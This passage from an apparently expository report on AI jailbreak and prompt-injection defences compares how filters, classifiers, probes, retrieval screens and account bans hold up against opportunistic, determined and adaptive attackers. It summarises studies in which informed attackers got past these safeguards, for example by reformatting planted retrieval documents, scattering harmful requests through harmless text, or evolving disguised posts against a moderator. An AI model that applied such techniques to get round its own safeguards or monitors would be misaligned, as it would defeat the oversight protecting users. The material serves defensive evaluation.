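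Counting attempts does not solve the problem either, because a person may think for an hour before submitting one prompt, while a program can submit hundreds in that time. Many entrants were also inexperienced, and because the prizes rewarded short prompts, people who had already succeeded kept submitting new versions. The share of submissions that succeeded is therefore a poor measure of the defences. In 17 of the paper's 30 comparisons, it was higher with the defence on. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and a better explanation is that the two groups of submissions came from different people or involved different amounts of effort.

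A more useful measure for a developer would be how many hours of skilled work each person puts in before their first success. This number would still vary with skill, but she could compare it with the hours in her specification.

### How much knowledge of a defence is worth

Only the MELON experiment separates the value of knowing the defence from the value of persistence. Knowing the defence mattered far more in a test reported in *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026). TriShieldRAG protects systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model to answer a question. The attacker plants false documents so that the model gives a false answer, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. The defence screens each document as it enters the collection, ranks the retrieved documents by trustworthiness, and has three models from different companies agree on an answer.

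The researchers tested the defence on 100 questions with a collection of 2.7 million passages and five planted documents per question. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, it cut the success rate from 79% to 1%. They then imitated an attacker who had read how the first screen works. This attacker made two changes to the documents' formatting, left the false text as it was, and used no computing and no test queries. All 500 planted documents got past the screen. Their scores fell from 0.500, exactly the threshold for blocking, to zero, because the original scores had come entirely from a single indicator. The other two layers did not compensate, partly because all three models read the same planted documents.

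With the reformatted documents, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against TriShieldRAG and 56% of the time with no defence. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence was no better than having none, which is slightly too harsh because the reformatting also weakened the attack. An attacker facing an undefended system would keep the original documents and succeed 79% of the time. The defence therefore lowered the best success rate in the study from 79% to 62%. That is a real reduction, but in a test with uninformed attackers the success rate was only 1%.

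The team also ran every planted document through the screen before the test, and would have abandoned the test if the screen had caught any. Other testers could copy this precaution, because without it they may conclude that a defence resists informed attackers when the attack was simply badly adapted.

JBShield is a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. Its designers tested it against an attack adapted to it and reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. However, they did not describe the attack in detail, and its code was not public when Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test with 100 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B.

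Derya and Sunar knew everything about the defence, JBShield, but their first attack, which targeted only the model's refusals, succeeded in 1–6% of cases. Their second targeted only the detector, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the settings. The third targeted both and averaged 46.2%, with a maximum of 53.4%. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have largely confirmed the original claim. The best rate against the full version of JBShield, which also tries to correct the model's activations, was 30.7%.

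The third design may not be better than the second. Derya and Sunar calculate success rates only over the requests for which their program produced a candidate attack. The best setting of the third design succeeded on 53.4% of 88 requests, and the best setting of the second on 50.0% of 94, so each succeeded on 47 of the original 100.

They also propose a replacement for JBShield. Their best informed attack on the replacement succeeded in only 7% of cases and needed 13 times as much computing. This is promising, but the same people designed both the defence and the attack, as with JBShield's original 0% figure.

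A much simpler defence remained partly effective against attackers who knew about it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built from a table of how often pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The filter rejects any prompt containing eight consecutive tokens whose pairs are too rare. Its threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary text through, and it needs no graphics processor.

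The filter stopped the strongest attack in its original form. After the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, it succeeded on an average of 82% of harmful requests across ten open-weight models, compared with 89% without the filter. Three of the ten models accounted for about three-quarters of this drop. On Llama 2 7B the rate fell from 82% to 63%, but on Starling 7B it stayed at 96%. Even attackers who knew about the filter generally needed more computing to achieve the same result.

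Adapting the attack also took skill. Boreiko and colleagues' first versions were weak, and they improved them after talking to the original attack's inventors. Few real attackers could get that help, but many would not need to adapt their attacks, because the filter targets odd-looking text. The average success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in fluent language, was 13% with or without the filter.

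### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about whether defences should have to withstand the strongest possible attacker. Nasr's team thinks they should, and argues that a defence that fails against any one of its methods is not robust. The team sets no practical limit on the attacker's computing power, and aims to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. It says a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day lacks the kind of security that a good cipher has.

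This standard assumes that the attacker knows the design, which is Kerckhoffs's principle, and also that he has unlimited resources, which the principle does not require. Cryptographers can make the second assumption because some ciphers survive even then. All twelve defences in the study failed, so a pass-or-fail verdict would not help a developer choose between PIGuard and Spotlighting. The team says that filters are still useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

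The twelve failures do not depend on the generous assumption, however. In every combination of model and defence on AgentDojo, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, few enough for many attackers to make.

Wang and colleagues want testers to imitate what real attackers might do. They argue that an attack relying on unlimited undisguised queries is unrealistic if the provider can close accounts and repair weaknesses. They also say testers should assume that an attacker who has a model's weights can retrain the model, which usually takes little effort and removes its safeguards. By this reasoning, the attacker in the JBShield study is odd because he has full access to the weights but uses it only to write better prompts. Wang's team accepts that such tests can still help a developer who wants an especially robust model behind a commercial interface.

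The argument about limited queries is sound for a private filter on a service that checks its customers' identities, but weaker elsewhere. The informed attacker in the TriShieldRAG study made no queries, so closing accounts would not have stopped him. Someone who can download a filter can practise against it privately and send only the finished attack to the provider. A realistic attacker model also requires evidence about real attackers, which is scarce, and a developer who has to guess may choose an attacker that her safeguards happen to stop.

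Wang's team also warns against relying on success rates. A tester who tries one jailbreak, finds that it works and stops will report a 100% success rate. If the tester also tries 99 that fail, the rate drops to 1%, even though the model is just as vulnerable. This problem affects both worst-case and realistic tests, and is a good reason to report what it took to find the first success.

The two positions are closest on systems that could do the most harm. Wang's team expects monitoring and bans to prevent most harm when it builds up over many requests, but accepts that refusing every harmful request is critical when a single answer could be catastrophic. For a system that could give such an answer, a developer can assume that the attacker knows the whole design but has a limited budget, as in the adaptive profile for the frontier model. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle without requiring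 a defence that nobody knows how to build. The budget should be large, because the developer may be wrong about who will attack.

Rando and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that nobody can find the worst case. Without a bound on attacks or a formal definition of harm, a program cannot search for it systematically, and people still find attacks that automated methods miss. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. They also criticise developers who rely on complexity and secrecy, which can protect users for a while but keep outsiders from testing the defence properly.

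This argument counts against claims that a defence is robust, but not against claims that it is broken. One working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whether or not a worse one exists. If informed testers find no working attack, the worst case is still unknown.

Rando's team suggests studying smaller problems with clear limits, such as attacks that may change a sentence only within set bounds, so that researchers can make firmer statements. Boreiko's team offers its filter as one such limit, since every attack must consist of text that passes it. The filter makes attacks easier to compare, but it excludes only strange-looking text. Clear limits also do not guarantee a solution. Image researchers have had an agreed limit on pixel changes for more than a decade, and their best-defended models still make many more mistakes on manipulated images than on ordinary ones.

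## Choosing defences for each tier and counting their cost

After deciding which tier of attacker to withstand, a developer has to choose safeguards that can do so. The developer pays for the computing and staff each safeguard needs, and users may wait longer for answers, have harmless requests refused or give up some privacy. The table lists the main kinds of safeguard, roughly from the easiest to get past to the hardest. The tiers it assigns are judgements, because few studies have tested one safeguard against all three kinds of attacker.

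| Safeguard | Attackers it mainly stops | Compute and delay | Effect on harmless users | Staff and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Opportunistic, if it recognises the attack | Almost none | Few false refusals if the rules are narrow | Someone has to update the rules |
| Refusal training | Opportunistic, especially plain requests | Training for each model, nothing per request | Can cause many false refusals | Little of either |
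| Trained classifiers | Opportunistic and many determined | About 1–24% more compute in Anthropic's systems | Under 0.5% of traffic refused in the later systems | Testers and retraining; software reads every message |
| Monitor on internal signals | Similar to classifiers, but weak alone against adaptive | Almost none | Depends on the threshold | Developer has to refit it for each model |
| Account monitoring and bans | Determined | Little | Some people lose their accounts wrongly | Investigators; records of what users ask |
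| Verified access | Anyone who cannot pass the check | A wait before first use | Shuts out legitimate users without credentials | Staff to check applicants; identity documents |
| Withholding a capability | All three tiers, if the model really lacks it | None per request | Everyone loses the capability | Little of either |

### Pattern filters and refusal training

A pattern filter looks for surface features such as forbidden words, the wording of a known jailbreak or strings of characters that don't occur in ordinary writing. It stops only attackers whose prompts have those features. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter blocked all 100 harmful requests that carried a string of odd characters, but none of 100 fluent jailbreaks. It also blocked no harmless requests in the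 main test set. Such a filter is worth having because it costs almost nothing, but the developer has to know which attack it is for.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It adds no cost per request and stops most people who simply ask, as FAR.AI's baseline showed. It does much less against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran jailbreaks about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded. They used only jailbreaks that worked on a model without refusal training, so the success rate would be lower for jailbreaks picked at random.

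A model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attack succeeded on about 74% of harmful requests to Vicuna 7B and 15% of those to Llama 2 7B. But Llama refused half of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Vicuna refused 8%. The two models differ in other ways, so refusal training may not explain the whole gap.

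### Trained classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented safety filters of this kind. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each entry, and software translates them, rewords them and wraps them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains smaller language models on these samples to recognise forbidden content. In the 2025 version, one classifier reads the user's message and another scores the answer token by token as the model writes it. Users can therefore read the answer as it is written, and the system stops it partway if the score gets too high.

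Sharma and colleagues tested an early prototype with a public bounty programme. An estimated 183 people spent about 4,700 hours on it, for prizes of up to $15,000. The team described the system's architecture to them, so this came closer than most tests to the adaptive tier. No report contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One seemed to, but the participant had exploited a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. Developers should therefore also test the software around a classifier.

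The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which no commercial service could accept. An improved version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version cut the success rate of the jailbreak collection from 86% to less than 5%. But people did not attack it, so the bounty results and the low refusal rate come from different systems. The refusal figure is also rough, because it rests on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

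Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. An unprotected model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The entrants had written these prompts to get past a model that already had refusal training, so the comparison understates how much the training helps against cruder attempts.

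### Cheaper classifiers and monitors on internal signals

Testers later got around the 2025 design by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text or by getting the model to disguise its answer. Each classifier checked only one side of the exchange, which could look harmless on its own. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

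*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
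| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Internal monitor first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The savings come from using an expensive classifier only where a cheap one is suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which quickly discarded most of the negative examples and spent more computing only on ambiguous ones. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per request, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *f* of requests, the average cost is

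*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. With *c*₂ = 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage uses more than three-quarters of this because it reads everything. The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a monitor that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055, an eighth of the third system's.

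The monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham's team estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In training, the team averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. For the suspicious cases, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the large classifier's.

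If the previous generation needed about as much computing as the 2025 system, the newest one adds less than 1% to the model's computing (3.5% of 23.7%). The evidence for this saving is better than the evidence for greater robustness. The fourth system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks per attempt, but that rate is based on only one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and prizes also changed between tests.

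Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system either, but expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The fourth system could also have one, although testers found none in about 1,700 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, but their own rebuilt version of the last generation refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the new design. The 0.05% was measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the system running in the background. It includes refusals of any real attacks, so the false refusal rate is at most 0.05%. But particular users can face far more false refusals than the average. The 2025 system's false refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often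 than the classifiers did.

A probe can also fail completely against an informed attacker. One of the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna, but none of 300 prompts from an automated attack that could check each candidate against the probe. Their probe read a single layer of an old, small model, while Anthropic's reads all layers. Customers of a commercial service also can't query its probe directly. Even so, a developer who expects adaptive attackers should not rely on a probe alone.

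### Accuracy and delay

Some developers ask a general-purpose language model whether a message is harmful instead of training a classifier. This takes little preparation but can be slow. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 filters and settings, with average delays from 0.04 to nearly 9 seconds. It scored each by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

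| Filter | Jailbreaks from a public set | Very long jailbreaks | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.162 | 0.773 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.608 | 0.432 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard | 0.636 | 0.494 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short instructions | 0.906 | 0.546 | 2.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed instructions | 0.927 | 0.574 | 4.49 |
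| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to reason first | 0.895 | 0.769 | 8.59 |

Kumar's team concludes that every gain in safety reduces usability, but their results support this only loosely. On the public jailbreaks, detailed instructions doubled Claude's delay and raised its score by 0.021, while telling it to reason nearly doubled the delay again and lowered the score. Reasoning did help a good deal on very long jailbreaks. Enkrypt AI's filter was one of the fastest and also did very well, which would mean better safety with almost no loss of usability. But Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI and compiled the long jailbreaks themselves, so someone else should repeat that comparison.

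A fast filter is useless if it misses nearly every attack. Azure's filter scored a perfect 1.000 on one set of harmless requests that sound harmful but only 0.010 on one set of attacks, which is how a filter that lets almost everything through would score.

Whether a delay matters depends on the product. A person who waits a minute for a long report may not notice two more seconds, but a voice assistant that pauses for two seconds before every reply would be irritating. The developer can hide some of the delay by running the filter while the model generates its answer.

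### A day's traffic

This invented example shows why the share of attacks blocked can be misleading. A provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks: 90 from opportunistic attackers, 9 from determined ones and 1 from an adaptive one. Its filter stops 95% of the opportunistic attacks, 30% of the determined ones and none of the adaptive ones. It also refuses 0.1% of harmless requests.

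The filter blocks 88 of the 100 attacks, but it also refuses about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about one in twelve blocked requests is an attack. It stops fewer than a third of the determined attacks and none of the most capable attacker's.

Suppose the provider adds a second stage that costs 20 times as much per request. Rechecking only the requests the filter already blocks could reduce false refusals but could not catch more attacks, so the provider makes the first stage flag more requests. It now flags 5% of harmless requests and 99%, 80% and 40% of the attacks at the three tiers. The second stage checks only the flagged requests. It confirms 98%, 75% and 25% of the attacks among them and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless requests.

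| | Requests a day | One filter blocks | Two stages block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 90 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| Determined | 9 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All attacks | 100 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost of filtering | | $100 | $200 |

The total rises by fewer than five attacks, but the provider stops twice as many determined attacks and halves the false refusals. Filtering costs twice as much, whereas running the second stage on every request would cost $2,000 a day.

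The two stages also reduce staff costs. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each blocked request, reviews take about 36 hours a day with the single filter and about 20 with the two stages. Developers seem to publish almost nothing about what such reviews cost.

Counting attacks also treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose a successful opportunistic attack does 1 unit of harm, a determined one 10, and the adaptive one 1,000 because the attacker publishes a universal jailbreak. The single filter blocks 88% of the attacks but prevents only 10% of the expected harm. The two stages prevent 20%. Almost all of the remaining harm comes from the adaptive attacker, whom neither system is likely to stop.

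### Accounts, identity checks and withheld capabilities

The two stages block 60% of determined attacks, but a determined attacker tries more than once. If attempts are independent, someone who makes five has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6⁵). Account-level monitoring addresses this by tracking what a user does over time.

The provider in the example cannot close an account after a single block, because that would close about 500 innocent users' accounts every day. It could wait for three blocks in one day. With 50,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, this rule would wrongly close only about three accounts a year if false refusals occurred at random. But some users get more false refusals than others, such as a toxicologist who may trigger the filter every morning, so someone has to read the conversations before closing an account.

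Even if an account is banned after its third block, the determined attacker has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one answer from it first, and gets two on average. With 30 accounts, the attacker gets about 60 answers. Bans are therefore most useful when an attacker needs many answers and has few accounts, and do little when a single answer is enough.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to keep and sometimes read what they wrote. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether European data protection law allows as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need. Ansari writes mainly about monitoring for regulators, but a company that keeps detailed records for its own use faces similar objections.

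Verified access means the developer offers a sensitive capability only to people who have proved who they are and why they need it. It can stop an adaptive attacker whom no filter would stop, because she never gets to send a request. It can also reduce false refusals, since the developer can relax the filter for the toxicologist once she has passed the check. But somebody has to check the applicants, and a capable researcher without a well-known employer may fail. Ansari points out that such checks are easier when a provider rents computing to a few large customers for long periods than when it handles huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Verification also can't reveal intentions, so the radicalised graduate researcher in Zhang's example would probably pass.

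The last option is to withhold the capability by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training, disconnecting a tool or not releasing the model. No jailbreak can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, so this protection doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But an attacker may be able to supply the missing material, for example by pasting a scientific paper into the chat. The main drawback is that honest users lose the capability too. That loss can be tiny, as with the shop that limits its chatbot's vouchers to £5, or very large if the model would have helped to develop vaccines.

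### A published rating of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways of controlling how people use AI models, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It rates 13 as adequate against low-capability users, 6 against medium-capability users and 3 against high-capability users. Output filtering counts as adequate only against low-capability users.

Ansari assigned these ratings alone, based on judgement rather than tests. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, but mainly to check how close each was to practical use, not how well it would withstand attackers. Where AI providers differ, Ansari generally rates the most protective version, so a customer of another provider may have less protection.

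The three levels describe attackers' resources, and the highest includes intelligence services, so they don't correspond to opportunistic, determined and adaptive attackers. The totals also don't measure how much protection is available, because the list includes mechanisms that do little against jailbreaks, such as monitoring electricity use. The taxonomy is most useful for showing that a measure already on the market may work only against weak attackers.

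### When layers add protection

Every safeguard has gaps, so developers usually combine several. Timm and colleagues recommend screening a model's input, reasoning and output, and compare this to designing a plane to land safely after one engine fails. The comparison holds only if the safeguards fail independently, as engines usually do. But an attacker may look for one prompt that defeats all the safeguards.

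Suppose two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks. The share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10% and their misses are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), only 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%. If the filters miss exactly the same attacks, it is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing.

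Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards: a guard model, two probes, two pattern filters, an instruction that primes the model to refuse, and a method that scrambles copies of the prompt and takes a vote. They ran an automated attack against each safeguard alone and then against the combinations. The table shows the results on Vicuna, with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

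| Safeguards | Harmful attempts that succeeded (of 300) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Scrambling alone | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard model reduced successful attacks from 3% to 2%, a difference that may be due to chance. It also more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. The full combination refused 23 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change the prompt or instructions, which can affect how the others respond.

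A developer who multiplied the attack's success rates against each of the six weaker safeguards would have expected it to succeed 14% of the time, not 57%. Much of that error arises because the attack fails on about a quarter of the requests even without any safeguard, and multiplying the six rates counts those failures six times.

The study also found little evidence that the safeguards share blind spots. Among the six weaker ones, pairwise correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack without any safeguard correlated at 0.62, mostly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The safeguards are therefore not independent, but the overlap may come more from the requests than from how the safeguards work.

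The guard model's success depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests, attacks got past the guard 19% of the time instead of 3%, although this method tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A system with seven layers can thus depend on one layer that may be weak against a different attack. The experiments used two small models from 2023, so the percentages don't carry over to current products. But the experiments show that a developer has to attack the assembled system, because results for the separate parts don't predict how it will perform.

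How the developer combines the safeguards also matters. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's system, any layer could block a request, so false refusals added up. Anthropic's newest system averages the probe's and the classifier's scores and makes one decision. On stored jailbreaks, their judgements overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the average score did better than either alone. This is a good reason to combine detectors that work differently and to set one threshold for the combined score.

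### Two expensive mismatches

The garden-tool shop from the earlier example loses about £500 a year to copied jailbreaks. Suppose it buys a strict filter that refuses 3% of its 20,000 yearly customer questions. Many of those 600 questions will be about weedkiller, rat poison or axes, because those words trigger the filter. If one in ten would have led to a sale with a £20 profit, the shop loses £1,200 a year in profit to prevent at most £500 of damage. Customers may also leave if a slow filter makes them wait eight seconds for an answer.

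The opposite mistake is to protect a dangerous capability with a pattern filter. A frontier model developer could test Alotaibi and Ahmed's improbable-text filter on requests containing strings of odd characters and see it block every one. But the determined group in the biology example would write fluent requests, so the filter would stop none.

For that model, even a very strict classifier may be practical if it covers only the dangerous subject. Suppose 5,000 of a million daily requests concern advanced biology, and a classifier refuses 44% of them, the share that Anthropic's prototype refused across all traffic. That is 2,200 refusals, or 0.22% of the total. Nearly all of them would affect biologists, so the developer should also offer verified access, with staff to handle the applications.

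## Keeping the tiers accurate after release

The main objection to sorting attackers into tiers is that an attack can spread far beyond the tier that produced it. Suppose an adaptive attacker spends $10,000 finding a universal jailbreak and posts it on a forum, and 1,000 other people use it for free. A developer who assumed that opportunistic attackers couldn't afford a $10,000 attack would be wrong about almost everyone who used it.

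The tiers are still useful because they show who could find a jailbreak in the first place. The developer must then estimate how many people will use it before she stops it. She can prepare by adding the best attacks from her own adaptive-tier tests to the collection of copied attacks, since opportunistic attackers would be pasting any that leaked the next day.

Some jailbreaks never spread. Posting a jailbreak reveals it to the provider, so a group that wants to keep using it has a good reason not to share it.

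### Repairing a jailbreak before it spreads

If a shared jailbreak can reach 1,000 people, the speed of detection and repair matters as much as the filter's initial strength. Suppose the number of users starts at one and doubles every day, reaching 1,024 after ten days. If the provider blocks the jailbreak after five days instead, only 32 people have used it, and the cost of finding it rises from about $10 to about $310 per user. Doubling the total cost of finding the jailbreak, without blocking it sooner, would raise the cost per user only to about $20.

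Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a provider could repair a filter after seeing one example of each new kind of jailbreak. They used six kinds of attack on three models, each behind an input filter. For each kind, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the example with different harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the filter on these imitations and harmless messages.

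Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. It cut the rate by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen, such as the same trick with an extra layer of encoding. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the team retrained the filter on the bare examples, 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. A cheaper repair, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the variants. The retrained filter refused hardly any more harmless messages than before, perhaps partly because it had trained on messages from the same collection.

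These results depend on the provider noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that some slower check, such as human review, can identify harmful answers after users have received them. They also say that providers can rely on rapid repair only if they detect and fix jailbreaks quickly and no single failure can do great harm. The method therefore suits attacks that need many exchanges with the model, but is inadequate where one answer could be catastrophic.

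Bug bounties can speed up detection, because they give finders a reason to report a jailbreak instead of posting it. The finder in the example would profit from any reward above $10,000. But developers don't seem to publish figures on how often a bounty report arrives before anyone has misused the jailbreak, or on how long they take to fix it, so outsiders can't tell whether a fix takes hours or months.

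Nobody can repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model, as Zhang points out, so its developer has to choose a tier that will still be right years later.

### Software that does the probing

Persistence used to take time and patience, but software can now automate it. In Franco's study of Claude models, an open-weight model wrote most of the jailbreak attacks without an expert's help. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which people disguise forbidden posts to get them past a platform's moderation system.

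The Alibaba team collected 5,002 texts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. They include advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam, disguised with similar-sounding words, split characters or coded expressions. The team first asked seven leading language models to moderate the unaltered texts, and the models missed 38.4% on average. This rate can't be generalized to all harmful posts, because every text in the set had already got past one system.

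Another language model then rewrote the texts over 12 rounds. After each round, it received feedback on which versions the moderator had blocked and why, and revised its approach. By the end, 80.3% of the texts got past the moderator while still conveying their harmful meaning, according to an automated judge. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. Jian and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but it counts as determined under the tiers used here. The model got more feedback than most real users, who see that a platform has removed their post but don't get a full explanation.

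The team's own check doesn't establish its claim that 80.3% is a cautious lower bound. Human reviewers found that about 16% of the rewrites the judge had accepted no longer conveyed anything harmful. They also found harmful meaning in 77% of those it had rejected. If these error rates hold for the seven leading models, the true figure is between about 67% and 82%, still far above 38.4%.

The results depend heavily on the model that does the rewriting. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp got 73.0% of the texts through. Qwen3-32B got 39.9% through, barely more than the 37.1% of unchanged texts that Gemini missed. GPT-5.5 got only 12.3% through, mainly because it refused, added warnings or removed the harmful content. Part of this gap may come from the judging, since each model judged its own rewrites. Still, a novice who wants to automate an attack seems to need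 a capable model that complies with such requests, and a specification should state whether the attacker has one.

Retraining helped much less in Jian's study than in Peng's. Jian's team trained three small models on 5,000 ordinary moderation decisions and ran the 12 rounds against each. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% on one model and rose slightly on the other two. The training data did not include the new rewrites, so this was not a test of rapid repair. But the software could revise its attack against the retrained moderator, whereas Peng's team prepared its test attacks in advance. A repair may therefore stop everyone who copied a jailbreak but not the person who found it, who can look for a way around the repair.

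EvoHarmBench covers only Chinese posts and does not measure how many harmless posts the moderators block. The goal in its experiment is to publish forbidden text, while a jailbreaker wants forbidden help, so the percentages don't carry over to chatbots. The experiment does show how persistently software can now attack on a person's behalf.

### Switching to another model

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists stopped by one provider's safeguards could "shop around" for a model that will help. This limits what a single provider can achieve by improving its own safeguards. Of the four models they tested, the two cheapest to break were Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where finding a universal jailbreak for hacking cost an estimated $206 and $581. If xAI repaired every weakness in Grok, an attacker could still find such a jailbreak for $581,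 provided that Gemini could do the job equally well. Making Claude Fable 5 twice as hard to break would not change the lowest price, because Grok would still be the cheapest.

One provider's strong defence does little to stop an attacker who knows how to use a less protected model that can do the same job. An open-weight model is an especially convenient substitute because no provider can monitor the attacker's requests or close their account.

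A weaker model can also help someone attack a stronger one. Jian's team tested rewrites evolved against one moderator on other moderators. Between 49% and 55% of the rewrites got through and kept their meaning, compared with 32–37% of the original texts. An attacker could therefore practise on a model that nobody monitors and send only the finished version to the provider with the better defences.

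A strong defence still helps when the protected model is much better than other models at the dangerous task, or when the attacker can't run an open-weight model. Switching models also takes time, particularly for someone who has built software around one. If providers share what they learn, each additional service an attacker tries gives another company a chance to notice them.

Attackers can also switch between one company's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes misuse of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse it found of the more capable Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities. Better safeguards could explain this, but attackers may have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. A provider that protects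 only its newest model should at least check what its older ones can still do.

### What providers see

Most published evidence about real attackers comes from the companies whose models they used. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's researchers analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

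Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of hacking techniques an account used was no better. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and got the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more. Unlike those accounts, the group had built software that let the model carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

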